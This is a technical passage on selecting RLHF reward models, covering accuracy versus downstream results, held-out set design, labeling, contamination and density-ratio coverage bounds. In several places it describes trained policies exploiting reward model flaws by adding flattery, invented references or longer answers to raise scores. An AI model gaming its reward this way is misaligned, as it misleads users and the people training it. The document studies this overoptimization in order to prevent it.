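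A team may care more about what fraction of the achievable improvement it gets. Under best-of-N, this fraction is $\rho$ instead of $\rho^2$. Noise widens the spread of the scores, so the apparent gain is $1/\rho$ times a perfect scorer's gain, and a fraction $\rho^2$ of that apparent gain is real.

| Pairwise accuracy | Share of the apparent gain that is real ($\rho^2$) | Share of a perfect scorer's gain achieved ($\rho$) |
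|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 65% | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Under these assumptions, accuracy would be the only metric a team needs. Two candidates with equal accuracy would give equal results, and moving from 75 to 77 percent accuracy would raise the gain from 0.71 to 0.75 of what a perfect scorer would achieve. There would be no harmful overoptimization, because the true reward would keep rising as long as the score did.

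The accuracy in these formulas is agreement with the true ordering, but measured accuracy is agreement with labels, which contain mistakes. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. If they err independently and at the same rate, each mislabels 16 percent of pairs, and a perfect reward model would agree with only 84 percent of the labels. A measured accuracy of 75 percent would then correspond to a true accuracy of 87 percent, and $\rho^2$ would be 0.84 instead of 0.50. This correction is rough, because labelers disagree mostly about pairs that are close in quality. Even so, it shows that leaderboard accuracies should not be used directly as values in the first column of the table.

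### Errors that are not noise

When Wen and colleagues plotted their reward models against this curve, using best-of-N with N = 1,280, some were far from it. They looked more closely at two of their gold reward models, one trained on clean labels and the other with 15 percent of labels flipped. With the clean-label model as gold, the gold reward hardly dropped as optimization increased, which fits the noise model. With the flipped-label model, it fell noticeably for nearly every candidate. Candidates of similar accuracy behaved differently under the two gold models.

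Noise can't make the gold reward fall. Wen and colleagues suggest that the fall comes from errors systematically tied to some feature of the response. An accuracy test can miss such errors. Suppose one response in a hundred ends with a line of flattery, which readers dislike but the reward model scores above everything else. About 2 percent of random pairs contain exactly one flattering response, so this flaw can lower accuracy by at most 2 points. A sample of 16 responses has a 15 percent chance of containing at least one with flattery. A sample of 1,280 is practically certain to contain one, and the reward model will pick a flattering response every time. A candidate with this flaw and 77 percent accuracy would look better on the held-out pairs than a 76 percent candidate with ordinary noise, but would be much worse to optimize against.

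### How well accuracy has predicted results

Accuracy correlated with the outcome in Wen and colleagues' main experiment, where the candidates differed in how many of their training labels were flipped. The Spearman correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. The mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate candidate was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, compared with about 0.31 for picking one of the nine candidates at random. But outcomes still varied considerably among candidates with similar accuracy. Wen and colleagues saw the same pattern with public reward models when they used each for best-of-32 and had GPT-4o grade the results.

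They attribute the weaker PPO result to PPO being the less stable and less localized optimization method. Restraining PPO with a KL penalty had mixed effects. In a repeat of the PPO experiment, increasing the penalty from 0 to 0.05 raised the Spearman correlation from 0.48 to 0.67 but lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.52 to 0.40, so accuracy predicted the overall ranking better but the winner less well.

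Wen and colleagues then sampled five responses per prompt and compared other metrics on the same candidates. These are the Spearman correlations with the outcome:

| Metric | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one pair per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, all pairs among five responses | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall's τ within each prompt | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Best-of-5 score | 0.666 | 0.670 |
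| Chatterjee's ξ within each prompt | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Chatterjee's ξ, a newer rank correlation, sorts the responses by one ranking and adds up the differences between neighbors' ranks in the other. The metrics that depend on order are nearly interchangeable. The gaps between them are mostly smaller than the variation Wen and colleagues got by resampling the responses, and the best of them beats ordinary one-pair accuracy by less than 0.05. Calibration error is close to useless for choosing a reward model, which makes sense because stretching or shrinking all of a model's scores changes its calibration without changing which response ranks first. Calibration matters more to someone who wants to read the scores as probabilities.

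The strongest result for any accuracy-type metric is the previously mentioned 0.87 correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results. Malik and colleagues built most of the benchmark from prompts with one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25 percent instead of the 50 percent expected with pairs. Each of these items is a small best-of-N problem, which probably explains part of the high correlation. The wide range of candidates would also help. Of the benchmark's six domains, factuality correlated best with downstream results, while mathematics was a particularly good predictor of downstream performance in mathematics and coding.

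One domain, Ties, scores margins as well as rankings. Its questions have several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model earns credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the gap between its highest- and lowest-scored right answers. A model that scores "red" far above "green" would pass an ordinary accuracy test but push a policy toward always answering "red". Ties was one of the two domains less correlated with the downstream results, though none of the seven downstream benchmarks tests for this kind of narrowing.

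Malik and colleagues' PPO results were much less clear, as the previous section described, and they conclude that a good accuracy score is necessary for successful training but doesn't guarantee it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) supports this with a more uniform set of reward models, which ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters and were all used in the same training recipe. Scores on the original RewardBench broadly followed reward model quality, but a higher score didn't always give a better policy on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers. Particular weaknesses in a reward model mattered more than its score. For example, the policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward partly by writing longer answers, while the policy trained with the largest one kept its answer length much steadier.

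### Ranking responses and ranking models

Frick and colleagues tested metrics against human votes, using the nine reward models and DPO-trained policies described earlier. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. The first contains 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of answers by 20 leading language models. The second tests whether a reward model distinguishes correct responses from incorrect ones. It takes prompts with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and coding tasks, from five benchmarks and includes 32 responses to each prompt from a single model.

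Plain accuracy on the human votes predicted the trained policies' ratings best. The two Athene reward models had the highest accuracies, 66.6 and 64.6 percent, and produced the two highest-rated policies, so a team choosing by this metric would have got the highest-rated policy. Several of the researchers who ran this study also built the Athene models. The tests of correctness predicted the ratings less well, and mathematics was the most informative of their five subjects. Scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with the ratings, possibly because all nine candidates already scored high on it. Malik and colleagues suspect that developers have also tuned their models to the original RewardBench, because scores on the old and new versions agree less well for outside models than for models they trained themselves.

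Spearman and Kendall correlations, which did well in Wen and colleagues' experiment, had almost no relationship with the ratings here. The results may differ because the teams ranked different things. Wen and colleagues ranked five responses to the same prompt. Frick and colleagues used each reward model's scores to rank the 20 language models that had written the answers, then compared this ranking with the one from human votes.

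Ranking whole models is far easier than ranking individual responses. The 16,038 votes give about 84 comparisons for each pair of language models, so a slight tendency to favor the better model is usually enough to put the two in the right order. Athene-RM-8B disagreed with more than a third of the individual votes, but its ranking of the 20 models still had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the human ranking. A scorer could even do well by recognizing each language model's style and ignoring what the answer says. That ability is useless in training, where the reward model has to distinguish between responses from a single policy. A "rank correlation" on a leaderboard may refer to the ranking of models or of individual responses.

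Frick and colleagues got the peak correlation of 0.80 mentioned earlier by putting scores for different prompt categories, such as coding, mathematics and easy or hard questions, on a common scale and taking a low quantile instead of the average. This gave the most weight to a reward model's weaker categories and improved the correlation for nearly every metric. They suggest this works because a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any category. That is plausible, but with nine candidates the improvement could easily be chance, and the correctness tests include a counterexample. InternLM2-7B-Reward picked the correct program in only 44 percent of coding pairs, which is worse than chance, yet it produced the third-best policy. Still, checking each candidate's worst category is easy and may reveal a weakness that matters for the team's own prompts.

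### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write out their reasoning before choosing between two responses, so an evaluator can check the reasoning as well as the choice. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues compared two such judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. They used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy in separate runs. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got sharply worse.

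On HelpSteer3, one of the three benchmarks, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had nearly the same accuracy, 74.7 and 74.1 percent, but differed in how often their reasons were right. For each pair, the researchers had Gemini-3-Pro, a much stronger model, explain why the preferred response was better and then check whether the judge had identified the same deciding factors. In their example, a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but gives the reply's bullet points as the reason. The reasons failed this check for 59 percent of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40 percent of Qwen3-14B's. The researchers define a fidelity score as the share of all pairs on which both the label and the reasons are right. It was 30.6 percent for RRM-32B and 44.5 percent for Qwen3-14B.

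On HelpSteer3, the fidelity score (the stricter score mentioned earlier) had a correlation of 0.95 with results after training, against 0.37 for accuracy. This gap depends heavily on RRM-32B. The published scores reproduce five of the study's six correlations if we assume that there were seven judges and that RRM-32B's policy averaged about 54.8. Without RRM-32B, the correlation on HelpSteer3 is 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, and on Preference Proxy Evaluations it is 0.65 and 0.92. A team that selected by accuracy on HelpSteer3 would also have chosen the best of the seven judges.

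The fidelity score was mainly useful for flagging one bad judge that accuracy had missed. That is valuable because selection is largely meant to prevent ruined training runs, but it is only one case. The check also has a built-in bias toward the model that writes the references, Gemini-3-Pro, which had the lowest rate of faulty reasons on all three benchmarks when tested as a judge. And the check can't be applied to an ordinary reward model, which outputs only a number.

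### Two adverse findings from 2024

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The finding held for all three qualities and all three policy sizes.

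The experiment can't support a general rule. "Highly accurate" here meant 69 to 77 percent, depending on the quality being judged. The reward models that graded the final policies were only 70 to 78 percent accurate, hardly better than the best candidates. By the noise formula, a 70 percent accurate grader has a $\rho^2$ of 0.35, so about a third of any gain selected by its scores would be real. Chen and colleagues also varied accuracy along with the number of training steps, from as few as 2 to several thousand, so an effect of long training could be mistaken for an effect of accuracy. Their explanation of why the moderately accurate models won also differs by task: the winner's rewards were higher and more varied for relevance, higher and less varied for factuality, and lower and more varied for completeness.

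*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites this study among several results showing that a more accurate reward model need not give a better policy, and examines how widely the scores vary across the policy's own responses. Shang and colleagues later proved that some ranking errors do no harm in policy-gradient training and that a few speed it up. These results mean that accuracy leaves out things that affect training, but they don't make lower accuracy desirable in itself.

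The other adverse finding concerns DPO and related methods. A DPO-trained policy's implicit reward for a response is the sum of its token scores, described earlier. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of $\beta$. They measured win rates by having GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO there was a weak positive correlation, but it arose only because larger models were better at both, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss did not predict the win rate any better than accuracy did.

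A DPO model's implicit reward ranks a pair correctly if training has raised the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, even if both probabilities have fallen. For example, if the chosen response becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the pair counts as correct, but the probability that both lost has moved to other text that the preference label doesn't cover. The win rate depends on that other text, so a team choosing between DPO checkpoints has to sample from each checkpoint and judge the samples.

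An implicit reward can still serve as a reward model for another policy, and accuracy then has its usual meaning. Implicit rewards have tended to perform worse than explicit reward models in this role. On *RMGAP*, the explicit reward model from Tulu 3, an openly documented training project, beat the project's DPO-trained model of the same size on pairwise accuracy, best-of-N accuracy and ranking consistency.

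## Choosing the prompts and responses in the held-out set

A reward model's accuracy depends on the pairs used to measure it. Shang and colleagues found that the small InternLM2-1.8B reward model ranks sixth of 13 for accuracy on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, but twelfth on RewardBench 2. The same gold reward labeled both sets, so the labeler can't explain the difference. A team that builds its own held-out set has to decide which prompts to include, which models write the responses, how far apart the responses are in quality, how many responses to include per prompt, and who labels them.

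### Matching the prompts to the task

Wen and colleagues sorted RewardBench's prompts into five categories and measured accuracy and best-of-N results in each. These are the Spearman correlations between the two, for their candidates with different shares of flipped training labels:

| Results on | Chat accuracy | Hard chat accuracy | Code accuracy | Math accuracy | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
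| Chat | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hard chat | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Code | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Math | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Safety | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Accuracy on math prompts predicts math results fairly well, and little else predicts them. A team choosing a reward model for best-of-N sampling on math therefore needs math prompts in its held-out set. Among the other categories, accuracy in one is a better guide to results in another. Accuracy on hard chat prompts even predicts results on ordinary chat better than accuracy on ordinary chat prompts does, perhaps because most candidate models get the easy pairs right.

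This pattern disappears under PPO. Reward model accuracy on math prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with the policy's math results, and accuracy in every other category had a higher one. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt influence each other during PPO. Best-of-N treats each prompt separately, but PPO updates one set of weights using all of them, so a reward model's mistakes on chat prompts can change how the policy does mathematics. The held-out prompts should therefore cover every category in the training run, including those the team cares less about.

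Held-out prompts that are only similar to the policy's prompts may not be close enough. Wen and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace a growing share of the held-out prompts with either rewordings that kept the meaning or new prompts from the same category. Rewording affected the best-of-N correlation less, but the Spearman correlation for PPO fell steadily as the share grew.

Reward models often change their rankings when the prompt's wording changes. *RMGAP* tests this with sets of three prompts that make the same request in different words, using the same four responses each time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which had the highest pairwise accuracy on the benchmark (70.0 percent), put the four responses in the same order for all three prompts in 58 percent of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model which ranked all four responses at once, had almost the same pairwise accuracy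 (69.8 percent) but kept the same order in only 16 percent of cases.

Consistency alone is not a reason to choose a reward model. Two DPO-trained models on the same benchmark kept responses in the same order in 56 and 59 percent of cases but got only about 55 percent of pairs right, and a model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent. The measure is also strict, because swapping the two worst responses counts as a failure. *RMGAP* includes no training runs, so it doesn't show whether consistency predicts output quality. But the test needs no new labels, since the preferred response stays the same when only the prompt's wording changes. It may also help separate candidates with similar accuracy.

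### Whose responses to use

It seems natural to sample the held-out responses from the policy that the team is going to optimize. Wen and colleagues tested this by keeping the prompts fixed and changing which model wrote the responses. The policy in their experiment was Llama-3-8B. The table shows how well accuracy on each set correlated with the results:

| Source of the responses | Best-of-N | PPO |
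|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (the policy) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RewardBench's original mix of models | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The policy's own responses gave the lowest correlation for best-of-N and the highest for PPO. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation of about 0.03 to 0.05 from resampling the responses. The PPO advantage also depends on the measure, because Qwen2-7B's responses were better for identifying the best candidate (a mean reciprocal rank of 0.60, against 0.55 for the policy's own). Wen and colleagues conclude that sampling from the policy may not be necessary.

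That conclusion might not hold for a real team's candidates. Random label flips probably cause errors on all kinds of text, so responses from any model would reveal them. But if one candidate overrates a pattern that appears only in responses from the team's policy, testing it on other models' responses would not reveal the error.

Shang and colleagues seem to disagree, because they found that the choice of held-out set mattered a lot. They measured the accuracy of their 13 reward models on UltraFeedback pairs, whose prompts they also used for training, and again on RewardBench 2. These correlations and selection regrets for plain accuracy come from their published scores:

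| Policy trained | Correlation, training prompts | Correlation, RewardBench 2 | Regret, training prompts | Regret, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.14 | −0.24 | 26 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.11 | −0.40 | 18 | 24 |
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.21 | −0.89 | 16 | 25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.34 | 0.18 | 3 | 6 |

RewardBench 2 is a worse predictor than the training prompts in every row, and Shang and colleagues conclude that prompts for evaluating a reward model should be close to the training prompts. But the gap in regret is only 2 to 9 points, and the training prompts weren't good predictors either. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on a different dataset, accuracy on that dataset's training prompts correlated at −0.26 with the results.

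RewardBench 2 was also useful in ranking the InternLM2-1.8B reward model second to last, whereas the UltraFeedback pairs put it near the middle. Training with this model made two of the four policies, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, far worse than before training, while the other 12 reward models improved both. But it also produced the best OLMo policy, so a team training OLMo would have been wrong to reject it.

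The two studies are compatible. Shang and colleagues' held-out sets differed in prompts, in the models that wrote the responses, and in format, since UltraFeedback has two responses per prompt and most of RewardBench 2 has four. The study therefore gives some evidence that prompts matter. It gives no evidence about whether a team should sample responses from its own policy, because neither set used responses from the policies they trained. Wen and colleagues changed only the responses and found little effect.

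To settle the question, researchers would have to vary prompts and responses separately. They could pair both training prompts and benchmark prompts with responses from the policy and from other models, then compare how well accuracy on each of the four resulting sets predicts the outcome of training. They should compare separately trained reward models and keep the labeler and the number of responses per prompt the same. They should also include a set of responses from policies late in training, because the initial policy's responses match what the reward model will score only at the start of the run. The next section explains why that mismatch matters.

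### Quality gaps and the number of responses

The quality of the responses mattered more than which model wrote them. Wen and colleagues ranked many responses to each prompt by gold reward, then built test sets by drawing the preferred and rejected responses from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy best predicted best-of-N results when the preferred response came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from the bottom. For PPO, it was most predictive when the preferred response ranked high and the rejected one came from the middle.

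Their explanation is that PPO optimizes harder, so the policy soon writes mostly high-ranking responses, and the reward model has to distinguish good responses from fairly good ones. This makes sense for PPO, but it is less clear why middling responses should matter most for best-of-1,280, which also picks extreme responses. The finding comes from one set of candidates, so it justifies including plenty of such pairs but not excluding all others.

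Frick and colleagues dealt with the same problem for questions that a program can check. They generally dropped a question if fewer than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of its 32 sampled answers were correct. This removes questions that are too easy, as well as multiple-choice questions whose few correct answers may be lucky guesses.

They also object to the common practice of creating rejected responses artificially, by asking a model to make a mistake or by altering the prompt, because such errors may not resemble the ones a policy makes naturally. Malik and colleagues used both methods in parts of RewardBench 2, but their results don't settle whether this is a problem. Factuality, the domain that best predicted best-of-N results, includes some deliberate errors. Like Ties, Focus was a weak predictor, and all its rejected responses answer a slightly altered prompt, but the downstream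 tests don't measure that skill either.

More responses per prompt also help, if labels are free. Wen and colleagues held the total number of responses constant and usually got higher correlations from more responses per prompt than from more prompts. The advantage shrank as the set grew, and there was little further gain beyond about 5,500 responses in total. Extra responses also helped with a different policy, Qwen2.5-7B.

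Human annotators using an efficient sorting method need up to seven comparisons to rank five responses, and the ranking gives ten labeled pairs. With 700 comparisons, they can therefore label one pair on each of 700 prompts or ten pairs on each of 100 prompts. The second option gives more pairs, but they cover far fewer prompts and are not independent.

Wen and colleagues simulated this tradeoff with noisy labelers, who preferred the better response 88 percent of the time when the gold rewards differed by 1 and 62 percent of the time when they differed by 0.25. For the same number of comparisons, extra responses per prompt still helped with best-of-N, though the benefit faded quickly on a small budget. They did not significantly help with PPO, so a team paying people to label pairs for a training run can use one pair per prompt.

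### Who labels the pairs

The labeler should apply the standard the team will use to judge the final outputs. If the labels come from another model, the choice of that model can matter more than anything discussed so far. Shang and colleagues repeated their Llama-3.2-1B experiment with a different gold reward, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which both labeled the pairs and measured the results. The correlation between accuracy and results, computed from their published scores, rose from −0.11 to 0.76.

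Some of this increase probably arises because five of the 13 candidates belonged to the same Skywork-V2 series as the new gold reward. Those five produced the five best policies by its scores. Without them, the correlation is 0.51, based on only eight models. A team that uses a model as its labeler should pick one unrelated to any of the candidates, or it may select the candidate most closely related to the labeler.

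Human votes partly reflect a taste for certain response styles, which a team may or may not want in its policy. When Frick and colleagues adjusted their trained policies' ratings for style, the ratings' correlations with reward models' accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while those with accuracy on checkable questions didn't change.

Labeling more pairs once is usually better than labeling the same pairs several times. Suppose each labeler is wrong about 16 percent of pairs, the rate estimated earlier for the InstructGPT labelers. These mistakes shrink the measured gap between two candidates to 68 percent of its true size (1 − 2 × 0.16). A majority vote of three independent labelers is wrong about 7 percent of the time, which leaves 86 percent of the gap. Tripling the cost per pair therefore makes the measured gap about 27 percent larger. Spending the same money on three times as many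 prompts reduces the standard error by 42 percent, which is as good as making the measured gap 73 percent larger.

### Public benchmarks and contamination

A public benchmark needs no labeling, but its prompts may also appear in the tests that researchers use to validate it. Frick and colleagues note that many of RewardBench's pairs come from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two tests of chat models. Wen and colleagues used MT-Bench to measure the results when they checked RewardBench accuracy on public reward models. The metric and the outcome therefore shared a source of questions, which could make the metric look more predictive than it would be on new questions.

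Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to avoid this. About 70 percent of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had put to AI models. They compared all the prompts with 20 widely used downstream tests and made sure none overlapped. This makes the benchmark's 0.87 correlation with best-of-16 results more convincing.

But the check doesn't show whether a candidate was trained on the benchmark itself, which is possible once the items are public. Overlap can also be accidental. Wen and colleagues trained their candidates on preference data that included votes on answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions, and RewardBench also draws on MT-Bench. All ten candidates shared this data, so none had an unfair advantage, but public reward models trained on different data could have one.

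A small leak can change which candidate the team selects. If a candidate with 75 percent accuracy has memorized the answers to 50 of 1,000 benchmark pairs, its score rises by 1.25 points, which is as large as the gap between many shortlisted candidates. If the training data is public, the team can search it for exact and near matches and remove the matching prompts for every candidate. The team should search for prompts as well as pairs, because the same question may appear with different answers. If the training data is secret, the safest option is to use prompts collected after the candidate's release. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is a real possibility for their benchmark, and note that they can replace its human votes with new ones from Chatbot Arena at any time.

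Public benchmarks are most useful for drawing up a shortlist. For PPO, Malik and colleagues recommend following the highest-scoring reward model's training recipe within the team's own setup, rather than simply taking the model itself, because this avoids a mismatch between the reward model and the policy.

### A held-out set for one training run

Suppose the team with eight candidates is planning a policy-gradient run for a general assistant, and people will judge the result. This held-out set would suit that purpose:

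| Decision | Specification |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,500 from the run's own prompt pool, with categories in the same proportions and no matches in any candidate's training data |
| Responses | 16 per prompt, 8 from the initial policy and 8 from a mix of other models |
| Pairs | One per prompt: 1,000 that set a high-ranked response against a middling one, and 500 chosen at random |
| Labels | One human judgment per pair, plus a second on 150 pairs to measure agreement |
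| Rewording | Two rewordings of 300 prompts, with the original labels |

The team can use a separate scorer, unrelated to the candidates, to find high-ranked and middling responses. This scorer only selects the pairs, and people still decide which response is better. The 500 random pairs are a safeguard, because the evidence for pairing high-ranked responses with middling ones comes from a single experiment.

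The labeling requires 1,650 judgments, which would take 110 hours and cost $3,300 at an assumed four minutes per judgment and $30 an hour. If two candidates disagree on 15 percent of the pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is 1 percentage point, so a 2-point gap is just barely detectable. Results for single categories will be much less precise. With 200 prompts in a category, an accuracy of 75 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, which is small enough to spot a serious weakness but too large to rank similar candidates.

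For best-of-16, the same 1,650 judgments would be better used on 550 prompts from the categories the team plans to serve, with four responses each. Three comparisons are enough to find the best of four responses.

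## Coverage conditions that tie held-out error to output quality

Every held-out metric depends on the assumption that a reward model's errors on held-out responses resemble its errors on the trained policy's responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model usually can't match human preferences on all responses, so training finds the best compromise for the responses in its data. Once the policy has changed, a different compromise would be better, so even unlimited preference pairs from the initial policy wouldn't make the assumption true.

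Coverage conditions limit how much worse the errors can get.

### The density-ratio bound

For a single prompt, let $\mu(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ in the held-out data, $\pi(y)$ its probability under the trained policy, and $e(y) = r(y) - r^*(y)$ the reward model's error, where $r^*$ is the true reward. The team can estimate errors under $\mu$ but wants to know the average error under $\pi$.

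The first step is to multiply and divide by $\mu(y)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,e(y) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,e(y) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w\,e], \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

Here $w$ is the density ratio, or how many times more probable a response is under the trained policy than in the held-out data. This step fails if the policy produces a response that could not appear in the held-out data.

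The second step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2]}$$

Finally, $\mu w^2 = \pi w$, so the first average equals the average density ratio under the trained policy. Call it $C$:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big| \le \sqrt{C \times \text{held-out mean squared error}}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right]$$

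If the two distributions are identical, $C$ is 1. Suppose instead that 10 percent of held-out responses use bullet points and that training raises this to 50 percent. Then $C$ is 0.5 × (0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × (0.5/0.1), or about 2.8. With a held-out root-mean-square error of 0.2, the average error under the trained policy is at most 0.33. A reward model reaches this limit if it overrates plain responses by 0.067 and bulleted ones by 0.6, which gives a held-out error of 0.2 and an average error of 0.33 after training.

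Best-of-16 can only output one of its 16 samples, so it raises a response's probability at most 16-fold. $C$ is therefore at most 16, and the same held-out error of 0.2 gives a bound of 0.8, which guarantees little if true rewards run from 0 to 1. When no two responses have the same score, $C$ is exactly $N^2/(2N-1)$, or 8.3 for N = 16, which lowers the bound to 0.57.

The bound limits the gap between the average score and the average true reward. The team also wants to limit regret, which in this theory is the quality lost compared with the best policy, not with the best candidate reward model. If training finds the policy with the highest average score, its regret is at most the average error under that policy plus the average error under the best policy, so the held-out data must cover both policies.

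### Why preference data need errors on differences

Preference data don't determine $e$. At best, they yield a score that matches the true reward up to a constant for each prompt, the offset described earlier (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024, *The Importance of Online Data*). If that constant is 5 for every prompt, the mean squared error is 25, even though the reward model is perfect for every practical purpose.

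The constant disappears if the error is defined on two responses to the same prompt:

$$\delta(y, y') = \big[r(y) - r(y')\big] - \big[r^*(y) - r^*(y')\big] = e(y) - e(y')$$

This still gives the team what it needs, because the gain over the initial policy is also a difference. If $y$ is drawn from the trained policy and $y'$ from the initial one, the average of $\delta$ is the error in the predicted gain. If the held-out responses come from the initial policy, only $y$ changes distribution, and the same derivation limits this error to $\sqrt{C \times \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\delta^2]}$. A proof that compares two new policies must change the distribution of both responses, so their density ratios multiply. This is why the guarantees of Song and colleagues grow with the largest density ratio rather than its square root.

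Even the differences are only partly observable, because a label records which response won but not by how much. Suppose the true gap between two responses is 5 and the reward model predicts 8. The squared error is 9, but under the Bradley-Terry model the two gaps imply win rates of 99.3 and 99.97 percent, which are hard to distinguish with a few hundred labels. Tang, Chen and He (2026) use the density-ratio bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* and acknowledge that its squared error typically can't be observed from preference labels. Accuracy and log loss are proxies for that error.

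### A response too rare for the test

Suppose the reward model has a flaw like the flattery described earlier, but it affects a hundred times fewer responses. One in 10,000 of the initial policy's responses ends with a list of invented references, and the reward model scores these above all others. The flaw lowers held-out accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points, and a held-out set of 1,500 random pairs has only a 26 percent chance of containing at least one such response.

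| How the team uses the reward model | Share of outputs with invented references |
|---|---|
| Not at all (initial policy) | 0.01% |
| Best-of-16 | 0.16% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 9.5% |
| Best-of-10,000 | 63% |
| Ideal policy under a KL penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 69% |

The best-of-N figures are the probability that at least one of N samples has the flaw, $1 - (1 - 0.0001)^N$. This reward model is good enough for best-of-16 but not for a long training run.

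The last row shows a case where ordinary responses all have a score and a true reward of 0, while flawed ones have a score of 1 and a true reward of −1. The extra point makes flawed responses 22,000 times more likely relative to ordinary ones, as calculated earlier. The average score rises by 0.69, but the average true reward falls by 0.69, a gap of 1.38. The KL divergence from the initial policy is only 5.7 nats, roughly what best-of-1,000 sampling can reach.

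The reward model's held-out root-mean-square error is 0.02, a tenth of the error in the earlier example. The density ratio explains the damage. $C$ is about 4,700, so the bound is 0.02 × √4,700, or about 1.4. The bound is almost exactly right here, though it is often far too pessimistic.

Finding no bad responses in a sample is weak reassurance. If 3,000 independent responses contain none, the team can be 95 percent confident only that the rate of bad responses is below about 1 in 1,000.

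### Forms of coverage

Theorists have proposed several coverage conditions. The stronger ones support guarantees for simpler training methods, but are less likely to hold.

Global coverage, the strongest condition, requires that no policy make any response more than $C$ times as probable as the initial policy does. For any response, there is a policy that always produces it, so the initial policy must give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C$. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, so $C$ would have to be at least that large.

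Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage. In their example, there are three possible responses, and the initial policy produces only the first two. A response's probability depends exponentially on its implicit reward, so if DPO's implicit reward is 0.1 too low for both and $\beta = 0.1$, they keep only $e^{-1}$, or 37 percent, of the total probability. The other 63 percent goes to the third response, about which the preference data contain no information. The implicit reward is still accurate to within 0.1 on every response in the data. This helps explain why, in the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues described earlier, the accuracy of a DPO model's implicit reward predicted its win rate so poorly.

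Online methods such as PPO avoid this failure because they compute the KL penalty on responses that the policy generates. A policy that generated the third response would receive an infinite penalty. Song and colleagues prove that if all scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the ideal policy's KL divergence from the initial policy is at most $2R/\beta$. The data then need to cover only the policies within that distance, a condition called coverage within a KL ball. The resulting guarantee has the same form as DPO's but with a constant that is never larger and may be much smaller.

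To test this explanation, they added a KL penalty to DPO, computed on fresh, unlabeled responses from the policy being trained. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts, the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats, and the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4 to 50.5 percent. The gains on general chat benchmarks were smaller.

But a small KL divergence doesn't ensure good coverage. Suppose a trained policy gives 1 percent of its probability to a response that had a probability of $10^{-20}$ under the initial policy. The KL divergence is only about 0.4 nats, but the average density ratio under the trained policy is $10^{16}$. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, which greatly reduces the effect of extreme values.

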